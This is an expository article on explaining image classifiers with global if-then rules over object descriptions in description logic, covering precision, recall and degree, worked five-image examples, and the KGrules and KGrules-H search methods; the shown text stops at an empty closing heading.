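# Explaining image classifiers with global rules over object attributes, and the trade-off between precision and recall

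## What is being explained, and in what terms

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "desert road". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of arithmetic using millions of numbers learned from labelled examples. They are often accurate, but nobody can tell from those numbers why a given image got its label. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to explain such outputs in terms a person can follow.

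One approach describes a network's behaviour without looking inside it, using if-then rules about the things in the images, such as "if an image contains a large grey cube and a large cylinder, the classifier puts it in class 1". A group at the National Technical University of Athens treats the search for such rules as a database problem. In *Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs*, Dervakos, Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2022) looked for search conditions that, given a set of images with descriptions, return those the classifier puts in a given class. In *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues then introduced faster algorithms and allowed rules to have exceptions.

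### Black boxes, single predictions and whole classes

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, call a classifier a black box when people cannot understand its reasoning and its output gives no clue to why it made its choice. By that definition, a network can be a black box even if its owner publishes every weight. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, say that deployed systems normally allow access only to their inputs and outputs. The Athens method needs only a set of images and the label the classifier gives each one.

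Guidotti and colleagues retell the case of a classifier that told wolves from huskies solely by the snow in the background. A *local* explanation accounts for one prediction, and for one wolf photograph it might point to the snow. A *global* explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over many images, such as all those it labels "wolf". Vasu and Mangannavar (2026), in *GLARE*, grant that local explanations help with auditing single errors but argue that they fail to reveal systematic biases. Snow in one photograph could be an accident, so we need a statement about the wolf photographs in general to show that the classifier has learned the wrong thing.

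The Athens rules fall well short of global interpretability as Guidotti and colleagues define it, which requires that a person can follow the whole reasoning that leads to every possible outcome. Each rule concerns one class and is based only on a particular set of images. Liartis and colleagues mention that a critic of the field has proposed the name "summary of predictions" for methods like theirs. That name is more accurate than "explanation", which they keep mainly because the literature uses it.

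Some systems arrive at global statements by pooling local explanations. Russo and colleagues erase one object at a time from an image, fill in the gap, record how far the classifier's confidence falls, and aggregate these effects across the dataset. Vasu and Mangannavar find small combinations of objects that suffice for a label in single images, store them in a database, and let users query it in ordinary English. The Athens group skips the local step and compares descriptions of whole images directly with the classifier's labels. This takes less work because it doesn't require altering images or running the classifier on them twice, but the comparison by itself can only show that an object and a label occur together.

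Both routes can produce too many rules. According to Vasu and Mangannavar, a faithful global explanation of a deep network trained on complex scenes might contain thousands. A user who gets them all at once learns very little, so someone has to choose which rules to show.

### Why the terms are objects and not pixels

The conditions in a rule can use a classifier's inputs directly when each input has a fixed meaning. For a table of patient records, a rule can use the columns the classifier receives, as in "age over 60 and blood pressure above 140". The individual numbers in an image have no such meaning. A colour photograph 224 pixels square, a common input size, enters the network as 150,528 numbers, and the pixel that shows a horse's ear in one photograph may show sky in the next. A condition like "the green value at row 90, column 112 is above 0.4" could therefore hold for every image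 in a class without helping a reader understand the classification.

Heat maps avoid part of this problem by colouring each region of a single image according to its influence on the label, so that a person can look at the bright patch and judge what it shows. But a patch over a giraffe's neck could indicate the giraffe, the pattern of its coat or the dry grass behind it. Russo and colleagues point out that a person has to interpret the maps by hand, and that the maps do not recover any structure across images.

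"Contains a giraffe" means the same thing for every image, so it can be used as a condition in a rule. Words for objects also form a hierarchy, which makes rules shorter. Liartis and colleagues imagine a classifier that puts every picture of a wild animal in the class "zoo". A rule written in terms of species would have to list them all, as in "a giraffe or a zebra or ...". Adding a statement that giraffes and zebras are wild animals shortens the rule to "if an image depicts a wild animal, then it is a zoo".

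The drawback of this readability is that the words come from whoever described the images, and the network may not use the concepts they name. Training a vision model for accuracy does not force it to use concepts that people understand, as Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) note in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*. Liartis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know whether the classifier uses the terms in which they describe the data. They do claim that their method lets the user control the vocabulary, so that a doctor and a software developer can examine the same classifier in different terms.

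They also argue that the method moves the likely sources of error from the explaining algorithm to the data and the terminology, where people can control them more easily. That seems right for a chair mislabelled as a table, but less convincing for attributes that always occur together. In their own example of a classifier of cough recordings, if every patient with a sore throat also had a short recording, nobody could tell from the data which of the two attributes went with the label. If nobody had noted the recordings' lengths, the rule would include only the sore throat, and the ambiguity would not even be visible.

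### The explanation dataset

Dervakos and colleagues use the term *explanation dataset* for a set of images that can be fed to the classifier, each with a description of its objects and their attributes. The rules are written in terms of these descriptions, but the classifier receives only the pixels.

Liartis and colleagues introduce the method with a classifier that sorts five patients with coughs into those who should seek medical advice and those who need not. The example below restates theirs with images, using a chair for a sore throat, a horse for shortness of breath, and two kinds of cat for a dry and a loose cough.

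| Image | What it shows | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a chair | another class |
| 2 | a horse | another class |
| 3 | a chair and a horse | domestic animal |
| 4 | a chair and a Siamese cat | domestic animal |
| 5 | a chair and a tabby cat | domestic animal |

The *positive set* of a class consists of the images in the explanation dataset that the classifier puts in that class. In symbols, with $F$ for the classifier and $M(a)$ for the image file that belongs to the name $a$:

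$$\text{pos}(C) = \{a : F(M(a)) = C\}$$

For "domestic animal", the positive set is images 3, 4 and 5. It excludes the horse in image 2 because the classifier does not label it a domestic animal, although most people would. A rule meant to describe the classifier has to reproduce its wrong labels as well as its correct ones.

The descriptions are stored as a *knowledge base*, a collection of statements from which a program can draw conclusions. They are written in description logics, a family of languages. In *A Description Logic Primer*, Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks (2012) list three kinds of building block for these languages: names for individual things, "concepts" that stand for sets of things (all cats, say), and "roles" that stand for relations between two things (an image *contains* an object). The statements are divided into facts about particular individuals and a terminology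 that relates the concepts to each other. Baader, Horrocks and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Description Logic*, compare the terminology to the schema of a database and the facts to its contents.

Image 4 needs four facts, in which o5 and o6 are arbitrary names for the two objects:

- contains(image4, o5) and Chair(o5)
- contains(image4, o6) and SiameseCat(o6)

The terminology of the example has four statements, and the sign ⊑ means that everything of the first kind is also of the second:

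- SiameseCat ⊑ Cat and TabbyCat ⊑ Cat
- Cat ⊑ Animal and Horse ⊑ Animal

Under the formal definition, the names of the classifier's classes must not occur anywhere in the knowledge base. Otherwise a label could appear in its own explanation.

Real explanation datasets have the same form but are much larger. Computer-generated scenes, such as those in CLEVR-Hans3, come with descriptions because a program placed every object. For photographs, Liartis and colleagues used Visual Genome, where each picture has a "scene graph" of its objects and the relations between them. They took the hierarchy from WordNet, a lexical database that links each sense of a word to broader ones, so motorcycles and cars fall under motor vehicles. Relations also have a hierarchy, in which eating and drinking fall under consuming. Describing their 273 photographs took 6,462 names for individuals (about 23 objects per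 photograph), 1,155 concepts and 226 roles.

When no descriptions exist, software can try to generate them. For a set of 250 handwritten digits, the same researchers used a program to detect the strokes and describe each digit as a set of intersecting lines, each with an angle, a length and a position. This took no human annotation, but they found the resulting vocabulary somewhat obscure. A reader of "a 45-degree line at the top centre that meets a vertical one" has to draw the lines before recognising a zero. One argument for object terms was that people can read them, and automatic description can lose that advantage.

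### Queries and matches

A *query* is a list of conditions joined by "and". It may use the concepts and roles of the knowledge base, with the letter x for the image that it is looking for and further letters for objects in the image. Here are two queries over the five images:

1. "The image contains a chair and contains an animal": contains(x, y), Chair(y), contains(x, z), Animal(z). Its matches are images 3, 4 and 5.
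2. "The image contains a cat": contains(x, y), Cat(y). Its matches are images 4 and 5.

A *match* is an image whose description, together with the terminology, entails all the conditions. No fact in the example has the form Animal(...) or Cat(...), so a plain search through the facts would return nothing for either query, and finding the matches requires reasoning. Image 4 matches the first query because it contains o5, a chair, and o6, a Siamese cat. Every Siamese cat is a cat and every cat is an animal, so o6 is an animal. Image 5 matches by the same reasoning about its tabby, and image 3 matches in a single step because every horse is an animal. Image 1 does not match because nothing in its description implies an animal, and image 2 does not match because nothing in its description implies a chair.

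Dervakos and colleagues give an even smaller example of how matches depend on the terminology. An image depicts one object, a wolf, and the query is for images that depict a wild animal. The image matches if the knowledge base includes the statement that wolves are wild animals. If that statement is removed, the image no longer matches, even though the facts about it are unchanged. A missing statement in the hierarchy can therefore change a rule's matches, just as a wrong fact can.

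Different letters in a query may stand for the same object, although readers of published rules tend to picture a separate object for each condition. A query for "a cat and an animal" matches any image with one cat in it, because the cat is both. Queries of this kind also cannot be used to count objects, so "a chair and a chair" matches the same images as "a chair".

Attaching a class to a query turns it into a *rule*. The second query then reads "if an image contains a cat, the classifier puts it in the class 'domestic animal'". The usual measures of how well a rule fits the classifier are precision and recall, which compare the rule's matches with the positive set.

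### When a fact is missing

The description of image 1 mentions only a chair. In an ordinary database, anything not recorded counts as false, so image 1 would contain no other objects. Description logics instead follow the *open-world assumption*, under which a statement remains open if the knowledge base neither implies it nor rules it out. Image 1 might therefore contain a horse that the annotator left out. Krötzsch and colleagues note that the statements typically capture only partial knowledge of a situation, and that many different states of the world may be consistent with them.

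An image matches a query only if it satisfies the conditions in all of those states. Logicians call such matches "certain answers". Image 1 does not match "contains an animal", because in at least one possible state it contains only the chair. If queries allowed the condition "contains no animal", Image 1 would not match that either, because in another state a horse is standing behind the chair.

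When the conditions are all positive and every consequence of the terminology is already written out among the facts, a query returns the same images under the open-world assumption as it would if the facts were complete. Liartis and colleagues use this equivalence in one of their proofs. If the description of image 1 omits a cat, the image won't match "cat" under either convention, but under the open-world assumption a reader may conclude only that the description does not establish a cat.

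This caution is sensible when descriptions are incomplete. Liartis and colleagues defend it with the example of the patients. If a record doesn't mention shortness of breath, the patient may breathe freely, or the doctor may have missed the symptom. Omissions are surely common in photograph descriptions that list about two dozen objects each.

It also rules out conditions that require something to be absent, which some classes need. Many images of the digit 1 consist of a single long line down the middle, so the natural rule would be "one such line and nothing else". No query can express "nothing else", and other digits can also contain a line down the middle. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the best rule for 1 that admitted no other digit matched two of the 30 images that the classifier had labelled 1. In FLUENT, a system by Mirhaji and colleagues, experts can write rules that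 require a concept to be absent, but the reliability of such rules depends on how good the evidence is that the concept is not in the image.

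## How correctness, coverage and exceptions are measured

Among the five images, the rule "contains a cat" matches only images that the classifier labels "domestic animal", but it misses image 3, which has the same label. The rule "contains a chair" matches every image in the class, but it also matches image 1, which the classifier puts in another class. To compare such rules, we have to count both the images they miss and the images they wrongly match.

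### When a rule is correct

Dervakos and colleagues write an explanation rule for a class $C$ as

$$\text{Exemplar}(x),\ c_1,\ c_2,\ \dots,\ c_n \rightarrow C(x)$$

Here $c_1$ to $c_n$ are the conditions of the query. In the knowledge base, "Exemplar" marks only the images of the explanation dataset, so the rule cannot apply to a chair or a cat inside an image. The rule counts as correct if it follows logically from the knowledge base, a statement that the listed images are the only exemplars, and the fact $C(a)$ for every image $a$ in the positive set. The statement about exemplars is needed because an unlisted image might otherwise contain a chair and an animal but belong to another class, and then the rule would not follow.

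Checking whether a rule follows from a knowledge base is a reasoning problem. The group's main theorem reduces it to a comparison of two lists. With $S$ for the knowledge base and $\text{cert}(q, S)$ for the matches of the query $q$, the rule is correct if and only if

$$\text{cert}(q, S) \subseteq \text{pos}(C)$$

In words, every match must be in the positive set.

The proof starts from the fact that class names never occur in the knowledge base, so adding the labels cannot change which images match. Suppose the rule is correct. Any match satisfies the rule's conditions in every state of the world that the knowledge base allows, so it belongs to $C$ in every such state. Only the added labels put anything in $C$, so the match must have one of those labels and is therefore in the positive set. Conversely, suppose every match has the label. According to the proof, the label is then present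 wherever the conditions hold, so the rule has no counterexample.

That last step only works if the descriptions are complete. Under the open-world assumption, image 1 may contain an unrecorded horse. It would then match "a chair and an animal" without having the label, so the rule doesn't strictly follow, although the group presents the corresponding rule for the cough patients as correct. The theorem does hold if we assume that nothing is true of these images beyond the recorded facts and what they imply. In practice the group tests rules by comparing the two lists, so it is safest to take "correct" to mean only that all of a rule's matches are in the positive set.

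Correctness in this sense applies only to the explanation dataset. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) uses a stricter standard, global consistency, which requires a rule to hold for every possible input that satisfies it. Checking this is computationally hard in general, so the earlier method MinSetCover checks its rules only against a database, much as the Athens group does, and Anchor, also an earlier method, aims for rules that hold with high probability. The 2022 paper reports that rules from both methods are often not globally consistent.

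### Precision, recall and degree

A rule with a single match is correct if that match is in the positive set, and so is a rule whose matches are exactly the positive set. Dervakos and colleagues added recall to tell such rules apart. When Liartis and colleagues later allowed rules to have exceptions, they also needed precision, and they used a third score, degree, to combine the two. With $Q$ for the matches of a rule and $P$ for the positive set:

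$$\text{precision} = \frac{|Q \cap P|}{|Q|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|Q \cap P|}{|P|} \qquad \text{degree} = \frac{|Q \cap P|}{|Q \cup P|}$$

An *exception* is a match that the classifier puts in another class. A *miss* is an image in the positive set that the rule does not match. Exceptions lower precision, misses lower recall, and both lower degree, which is also known as Jaccard similarity. These are the scores of four rules for "domestic animal", whose positive set is images 3, 4 and 5:

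| Conditions | Matches | Exceptions | Misses | Precision | Recall | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a chair and an animal | 3, 4, 5 | none | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a cat | 4, 5 | none | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| a chair | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | none | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| a horse | 2, 3 | 2 | 4, 5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

"Horse" matches two images, and only one of them, image 3, is in the positive set, so its precision is 1/2. It matches one of the three images in the positive set, so its recall is 1/3. Four images match "horse" or are in the positive set, and one of these does both, so its degree is 1/4.

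If precision were measured against the labels most people would give, the rule "horse" would have a precision of 1. A rule that is sensible about animals can therefore still score low if it describes the classifier incorrectly.

Degree depends only on the other two scores. Dividing the size of the union by the size of the overlap gives

$$\frac{1}{\text{degree}} = \frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{recall}} - 1$$

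Degree can therefore never exceed the lower of precision and recall, and it equals recall for a correct rule with at least one match. Degree also treats an exception and a miss as equally bad. "Chair" has one exception and "cat" has one miss, so "chair" scores higher only because it has three matches in the positive set and "cat" has two. A user who cares more about exceptions than about misses would rank "cat" above "chair".

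The names of these scores vary between papers. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that infer what an image shows from a network's neuron activity. It describes precision as a rule's correctness and recall as its applicability. "Coverage" is more ambiguous. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), it means the share of all test items that a rule matches, whatever their class. By that definition, "chair" has a coverage of 0.8 because it matches four of the five images, but its recall is 1.

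There is also an older vocabulary from the Athens group itself. In 2021, Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues, in *Semantic Queries Explaining Opaque Machine Learning Classifiers*, called a query an explanation if at least one of its matches is in the positive set. They then distinguished three special cases:

- An *under-explanation* has all its matches in the positive set, so its precision is 1. "Cat" is one.
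- An *over-explanation* matches the whole positive set, so its recall is 1. "Chair" is one.
- An *exact explanation* has the positive set as its matches, so all three scores are 1. "A chair and an animal" is one.

Requiring at least one match in the positive set excludes rules that match nothing, which the later definition of correctness allows. In the example, no image contains a chair, a horse and a cat together. A rule with those three conditions therefore has no matches and no exceptions, so it is logically correct. Liartis and colleagues set the precision of such a rule to 0, so the later paper's statement that every rule with a precision below 1 has exceptions is false for rules that match nothing.

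None of the three scores measures whether a person can read the rule, as Liartis and colleagues acknowledged in 2021. A rule with two conditions and a rule with twenty get the same scores if they match the same images.

### Rules with exceptions and sets of rules

Liartis and colleagues call a rule *correct with exceptions* if removing the Exemplar marker from certain images would make it correct. Those images remain in the knowledge base but no longer count for or against the rule. For example, the rule "If an image contains a chair, the classifier puts it in the class 'domestic animal'" is correct with image 1 as its exception.

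Any rule with a match in the positive set can pass this test if we allow enough exceptions. A rule with no conditions, which matches every image, becomes correct if we except images 1 and 2. Calling a rule correct with exceptions is therefore uninformative until we know how many exceptions it has, and precision gives their number relative to the matches. Liartis and colleagues would also show the user the exceptions, since an image that breaks a rule may reveal something about the classifier.

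Another way to deal with an incomplete rule is to add a second one. A set of rules matches an image if at least one of its rules does, so we can calculate the set's scores from the union of those matches. "A cat" matches images 4 and 5, and "a chair and a horse" matches image 3. Both rules are correct, and together they have a precision and a recall of 1. Combining correct rules always gives a correct set, because every image in the union was matched by a correct rule. But more rules give the user more to read, and a set with one rule for every image in the positive set would be little more than a list of those images.

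The precision of a set of rules is harder to predict when the rules have exceptions. "Chair" and "animal" each have a precision of 0.75, but together they match all five images with a precision of 0.6. Both rules correctly match images 3, 4 and 5, but each has a different exception, so the set has three correct matches and two exceptions.

Formica and colleagues combine rules that cannot overlap like this, because the rules follow separate paths through a decision tree and no image can satisfy two of them. They prove that the recall of such a set is the sum of its rules' recalls, and note that the same does not hold for precision. The set's precision is the average of the rules' precisions, weighted by the number of images each rule matches. In their worked example, one rule has 2,900 correct matches and 31 wrong ones, and another has 1,100 correct and 221 wrong. The recalls of 72.5% and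 27.5% add up to 100%. The precisions are 98.9% and 83.3%, and the combined rules are right in 4,000 of 4,252 cases, or 94.1%.

### Why precision tends to fall as recall rises

One query is *more general* than another if, on any dataset, it matches everything the other matches. We can make a query more general by dropping a condition or by replacing a kind of object with a broader kind, such as "cat" with "animal". This never lowers recall, because the query keeps all its old matches and the number of positives stays the same.

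Precision can move either way. Suppose a query has $m$ matches, of which $k$ are in the positive set, and a more general version adds $d$ matches, of which $a$ are in the positive set. The new precision is

$$\frac{k + a}{m + d}$$

which always lies between the old precision, $k/m$, and the share of the new matches that are in the positive set, $a/d$. Precision therefore rises if the new matches are in the positive set more often than the old ones were, and falls if they are in it less often.

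Both cases occur in the example. Generalising from "cat" to "animal" adds images 2 and 3, only one of which is in the positive set, so precision falls from 1 to 0.75 while recall rises from 0.67 to 1. Generalising from "horse" to "animal" adds images 4 and 5, which are both in the positive set, so precision rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and recall from 0.33 to 1. Raising recall therefore tends to lower precision, but does not always do so.

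Precision tends to fall as a rule is generalised. A correct rule has a precision of 1, so generalising it can only lower its precision or leave it unchanged. The most general rule has no conditions, and its precision is the share of all images that are in the positive set, which is 0.6 in the example. Any series of generalisations from a correct rule to this one therefore lowers precision by 0.4 overall, even if precision rises at some steps. The group's algorithms start with very detailed descriptions of single images in the positive set, which usually have no exceptions, so Liartis and colleagues expect the early queries to have high precision and low recall, and the later ones to have low precision and high recall.

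Generalising a rule can lower precision without raising recall. For example, dropping the animal from "a chair and an animal" lowers precision from 1 to 0.75, while recall stays at 1. An exact rule, if one exists, avoids the trade-off between precision and recall, but it may be too long to read.

We have to choose between precision and recall when no exact rule exists. This happens in the same five images for the class we have so far called "another class". Its positive set is image 1, which contains only a chair, and image 2, which contains only a horse. Image 3 contains both. A query cannot express "a horse and nothing else", so every query that matches image 1 or image 2 also matches image 3, and every rule with a match in the positive set has at least one exception. The most precise rule is "horse", with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.5. The rule with no conditions has a recall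 of 1 but a precision of 0.4, so here we can gain recall only by giving up precision.

### What a perfect score means

If a rule has a precision of 1, the classifier assigns every one of these images that matches the rule to the class, so matching is a *sufficient* condition. A recall of 1 makes matching a *necessary* condition, because the classifier assigns none of the images that don't match to the class. In an experiment with computer-generated scenes, Liartis and colleagues found that the query "contains a large cube" had a recall of 1, and turned it into the rule that an image without a large cube is not in class 1. Rules with a recall of 1 tended to be more general, while correct rules tended to be more specific.

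A rule can be useful even if only its precision or only its recall is high. We can use a necessary condition to exclude images that don't meet it, but not to determine which of the remaining images belong to the class. A sufficient condition identifies some members of the class, but images that don't meet it may also belong.

Incomplete descriptions affect the two readings differently. On the explanation dataset, omissions do not undermine a rule with a recall of 1, such as "contains a large cube", because the description of every image in the positive set lists a large cube. But someone who applies the rule to a new image with a sparse description may wrongly take the lack of a recorded cube as proof that the classifier will not choose class 1. Omissions can also hide a necessary condition. If the annotator had overlooked the chair in image 5, the recall of "chair" would have dropped from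 1 to 0.67.

A precision of 1 is less reliable, because missing labels can hide exceptions. If an image outside the class contains the objects that a rule names but its description omits them, the rule doesn't match the image and the exception isn't counted. Dervakos and colleagues found a likely case when they explained a network that classified photographs of animals. One of its correct rules was that an image with an ear, a plant and a nose is classified as a wild animal. Domestic animals have ears and noses too, but the annotators had not labelled body parts consistently. The researchers concluded that the rule probably reflected a flaw in the explanation dataset rather than unusual behaviour by the network.

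### The base rate

A rule with no conditions always has a recall of 1, so perfect recall alone does not show that a rule is useful. The precision of this rule is the *base rate*, the share of all images in the explanation dataset that are in the positive set. The same limit applies to classifiers that accept items scoring above a threshold. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that, as the threshold falls, the precision-recall curve always ends at a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of positive items.

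Dividing a rule's precision by the base rate shows how much its conditions contribute. In the example, the base rate is 0.6, and the ratio is 1.67 for "cat" and for "a chair and an animal", 1.25 for "chair" and 0.83 for "horse". A ratio below 1 means that the rule is less precise than a rule with no conditions. Among these images, those with a horse are less likely than average to get the label "domestic animal".

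Precision alone can be misleading when classes differ in size. Among the computer-generated scenes, "contains a cube" had a precision of 0.63 for class 2, while "contains a large cube" had a precision of 0.09 for class 1. But the classifier put 55% of the images in class 2 and under 6% in class 1. Dividing each rule's precision by its class's share of the images gives about 1.1 for the first rule and 1.6 for the second, so the second rule is more informative about its class despite its lower precision.

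The highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the base rate, so rare classes can reach much higher ratios than common ones. Siblini et al. (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, discuss an earlier measure, precision gain, which has the same maximum for every class. With $\pi$ for the base rate:

$$\text{precision gain} = \frac{\text{precision} - \pi}{(1 - \pi) \times \text{precision}}$$

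The score is 1 for a correct rule, 0 for a rule that does no better than the base rate, and negative for one that does worse. "Chair" scores 0.5 and "horse" scores −0.5.

The base rate depends on who chose the images. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) studies how precision varies with the ratio of positive to negative items when recall stays the same. Suppose we add nine more photographs of a lone chair to the example, and the classifier puts them all in another class. The rule "chair" still has a recall of 1, but it now has ten exceptions and its precision drops from 0.75 to 0.23, although neither the classifier nor the rule has changed. Precision figures from two explanation datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

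Researchers who compare whole methods often report *fidelity*, the share of items on which the rules and the classifier agree. For a single class, a rule agrees with the classifier on an image if it matches an image in the positive set or doesn't match one outside it. The rule "a chair and an animal" has a fidelity of 1, "cat" and "chair" each have 0.8, and "horse" has 0.4. Fidelity is a poor guide to rare classes because it counts every image that a rule correctly doesn't match. Under 6% of the computer-generated scenes were in class 1, so a rule that matched nothing would have had a fidelity of over 94% for that class, with a recall of 0.

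## How the rules are found

We score a rule by comparing its matches with the positive set, but to find one we have to work backwards from the positive set to a query that returns it. Database researchers call this *query reverse engineering*. Liartis and colleagues describe its usual purpose as helping people who don't know a query language. The user marks some results as wanted or unwanted, a program proposes a query, and the user marks more results until the query is right. A classifier makes this exchange unnecessary because its labels already divide all the images into wanted and unwanted ones.

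In symbols, with $P$ for the positive set and $N$ for all the other images, we want a query $q$ such that

$$P \subseteq \text{cert}(q, S) \quad \text{and} \quad N \cap \text{cert}(q, S) = \emptyset$$

The first condition requires a recall of 1, and the second requires a precision of 1. Often no query meets both, so a practical method must also return good approximations.

### Why trying every query fails

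We cannot always find the rules by computing the matches of every query and keeping the queries that come closest to the positive set, because there can be infinitely many queries. In the descriptions of handwritten digits, if line A intersects line B, then B also intersects A. An image with two such lines matches "a line that intersects a line". It also matches "a line that intersects a line that intersects a line", because different letters in a query may stand for the same object, so we can go back from B to A. We can lengthen this chain forever, and each version is a different query.

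The number of possible sets of matches is finite but can grow exponentially with the number of images. Five images have 32 subsets, and 273 photographs have $2^{273}$, a number with 83 digits. Queries can't necessarily produce all of these subsets. In the five-image example they can produce only ten of the 32, counting the empty set, and no query returns exactly images 1 and 2. Different queries can also return the same set, as "a cat" and "a chair and a cat" both return exactly images 4 and 5.

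Finding the matches for even one query can be slow. With about 23 objects in a photograph, there are $23^6$, or about 148 million, ways to assign six letters to them. A naive program may have to try them all to rule out a match.

### Two earlier searches

Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, used an existing program, DL-Learner. It takes a knowledge base and sets of positive and negative examples, and searches for descriptions that fit all the positives and none of the negatives. It favors short descriptions and, by default, returns approximate descriptions if it finds no exact one.

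Their first test used three pictures of outdoor warehouses as positive examples and three of indoor warehouses as negative examples. The pictures came from ADE20K, a collection of 20,000 annotated scenes, and the researchers treated its labels as if a network had produced them. DL-Learner returned ten descriptions. Some used the annotators' words, such as "contains a window", "contains a road" and "contains a building", while others used broader terms from the background hierarchy, such as "land area", that no annotator had written.

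The test shows that the approach can work, but six images are too few to choose between the possible rules. Windows, roads and buildings each separate the two groups perfectly, and so do two descriptions that require something to be absent, "contains no floor" and "contains no ceiling". DL-Learner can produce such descriptions because its language includes "not" and "or", which the Athens queries lack. In another test, it found that market scenes contain a "sentient agent", meaning people. One of the warehouse pictures also showed a man driving a forklift, but he was not in the annotations.

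According to Liartis and colleagues, a paper of 2020 by Croce, Cima and others had already framed explanation as query reverse engineering, but offered no algorithm. The Athens group's first exhaustive one was KGrules, which Dervakos and colleagues published in 2022. To keep the number of queries finite, KGrules considers only tree-shaped queries, in which the links between letters branch out from the image and never form a loop, and it limits how many links deep a query may go. It then works as follows:

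1. Construct every such query and compute its matches.
2. Combine all queries that have the same matches into one query with all their conditions. "A cat" and "a chair and a cat", for example, become "a chair and a cat".
3. Arrange the results in a graph in which a query sits below another if its matches are a proper subset of the other's.

The query that matches every image is at the top of the graph. If an exact rule exists within the limits, we reach it by walking down until the matches equal the positive set, and every query below it is a correct rule. Dervakos and colleagues prove that for each correct tree-shaped rule within the depth limit, the graph contains a correct rule that has the same scores and is at least as specific.

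This completeness is expensive. With $c$ concepts and $r$ roles, the number of tree-shaped queries with $k$ letters is on the order of

$$2^{kc} \cdot 4^{(k-1)r}$$

The five-image example has six concepts and one role. With three letters, one for the image and two for objects, the formula gives about four million queries, but there are only ten possible sets of matches. Most queries match nothing, and a program can skip every extension of a query with no matches. Dervakos and colleagues took further shortcuts in their implementation, such as keeping an arbitrary query for each set of matches instead of the most specific one. They warn that these shortcuts may affect the theoretical properties.

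### From single images to a list of rules

KGrules-H, the method of 2023, does not enumerate queries at all. The H stands for heuristic, a rule of thumb that guides a search without guaranteeing the best result. The method starts from complete descriptions of single images and generalises them step by step:

1. Write out every consequence of the terminology as a fact.
2. Turn the description of each image in the positive set into a query.
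3. Pick the two most similar queries and merge them into a more general one that matches everything either of them matched.
4. Put the merged query in place of the two old ones, and add it to the list of results.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until one query is left.

Each merge reduces the number of queries by one, so $n$ images yield a list of $n - 1$ rules. The search does not use images outside the class, and the method computes matches only after the list is complete. This avoids most of the computation needed for query answering, but it also means that KGrules-H cannot check during the search whether a rule matches images outside the class. It can only generalise as little as possible to try to keep such matches few.

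The first step isn't always possible. If the terminology contained the statement that every animal has a parent that is an animal, the cat in image 4 would need a parent, that parent would need a parent, and the list of facts would never end. The group therefore restricts the method to terminologies with a finite list of consequences, such as the hierarchies in its image experiments.

The second step produces the *most specific query* of an image, which contains everything the description says about it. To build it, we take all the facts connected to the image and replace the names with letters. For image 3 the result is

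$$\text{contains}(x, y_1),\ \text{Chair}(y_1),\ \text{contains}(x, y_2),\ \text{Horse}(y_2),\ \text{Animal}(y_2)$$

If image 3 matches a query, each letter in the query stands for something in the image's description, and each condition is one of the facts there. The most specific query includes a copy of all those facts, so no query that image 3 matches can be more specific.

A most specific query can still match other images. The query for image 1 is just "a chair", which images 3, 4 and 5 also match because their descriptions include everything in image 1's. If we were explaining "another class", those three images would be exceptions before we merged anything.

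To choose a pair for merging, KGrules-H uses a dissimilarity score. For each letter $u$ in one query it looks for the closest counterpart $v$ in the other. The distance $d(u, v)$ is the number of kinds stated for $u$ but not for $v$, plus the number of links that $u$ has in excess of $v$. The method adds up the smallest distances in both directions:

$$\text{dissimilarity}(A, B) = \sum_{u \in A} \min_{v \in B} d(u, v) + \sum_{v \in B} \min_{u \in A} d(v, u)$$

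The chairs in images 3 and 4 match exactly. The horse in image 3 is closest to the Siamese cat in image 4, since both are animals. The cat lacks only one of the horse's attributes, "horse", while the horse lacks two of the cat's, "Siamese cat" and "cat", so the score is 1 + 2 = 3. Images 3 and 5 also score 3. Images 4 and 5 score 2 because their animals differ only in breed.

KGrules-H therefore merges images 4 and 5 first, which gives "a chair and a cat". It then merges this query with the query for image 3, which gives "a chair and an animal". The results list both rules, each with a precision of 1. The first has a recall of 0.67, and the second is exact.

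The score is quick to compute because it compares letters only by their kinds and the number of their links. It can overstate how similar two images are, because two chairs in one image can both be matched to a single chair in the other.

### Merging two descriptions

Merging images 3 and 4 shows the operation more clearly than merging two pictures of cats. Liartis and colleagues work through the corresponding pair of cough patients. We treat each query as a graph, with letters as points and relations as arrows, and form the *product* of the two graphs. Every pair of letters, one from each query, becomes a letter of the new query and keeps only the kinds that both letters share. An arrow connects two pairs if the same relation connects their members in both original queries.

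Each image has three letters, so the product has nine. One is the pair of the two images, which becomes the new $x$. Four pairs combine an image with an object, and they drop out because no arrow connects them to $x$. The other four combine an object from image 3 with one from image 4:

| | Chair in image 4 | Siamese cat in image 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair in image 3 | chair | no kind in common |
| Horse in image 3 | no kind in common | animal |

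The merged query is "a chair, an animal, something and something else". The last two conditions add nothing, because any image with a chair already contains something.

A clean-up step removes each such letter if another letter has at least the same kinds and links. This never changes what the query means, because deleting a letter can only make the query more general, and replacing it with the other letter can only make it more specific. Both operations give the same result here, so that result must be equivalent to the original query. After the two surplus letters are removed, the merged query is "a chair and an animal".

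This query is the *least common subsumer* of the two descriptions, the most specific query that is more general than both. If images 3 and 4 both match a query, each of its letters has a counterpart in image 3 and another in image 4. Those two counterparts form a pair in the product, so the product also satisfies every condition of that query.

### What the method guarantees

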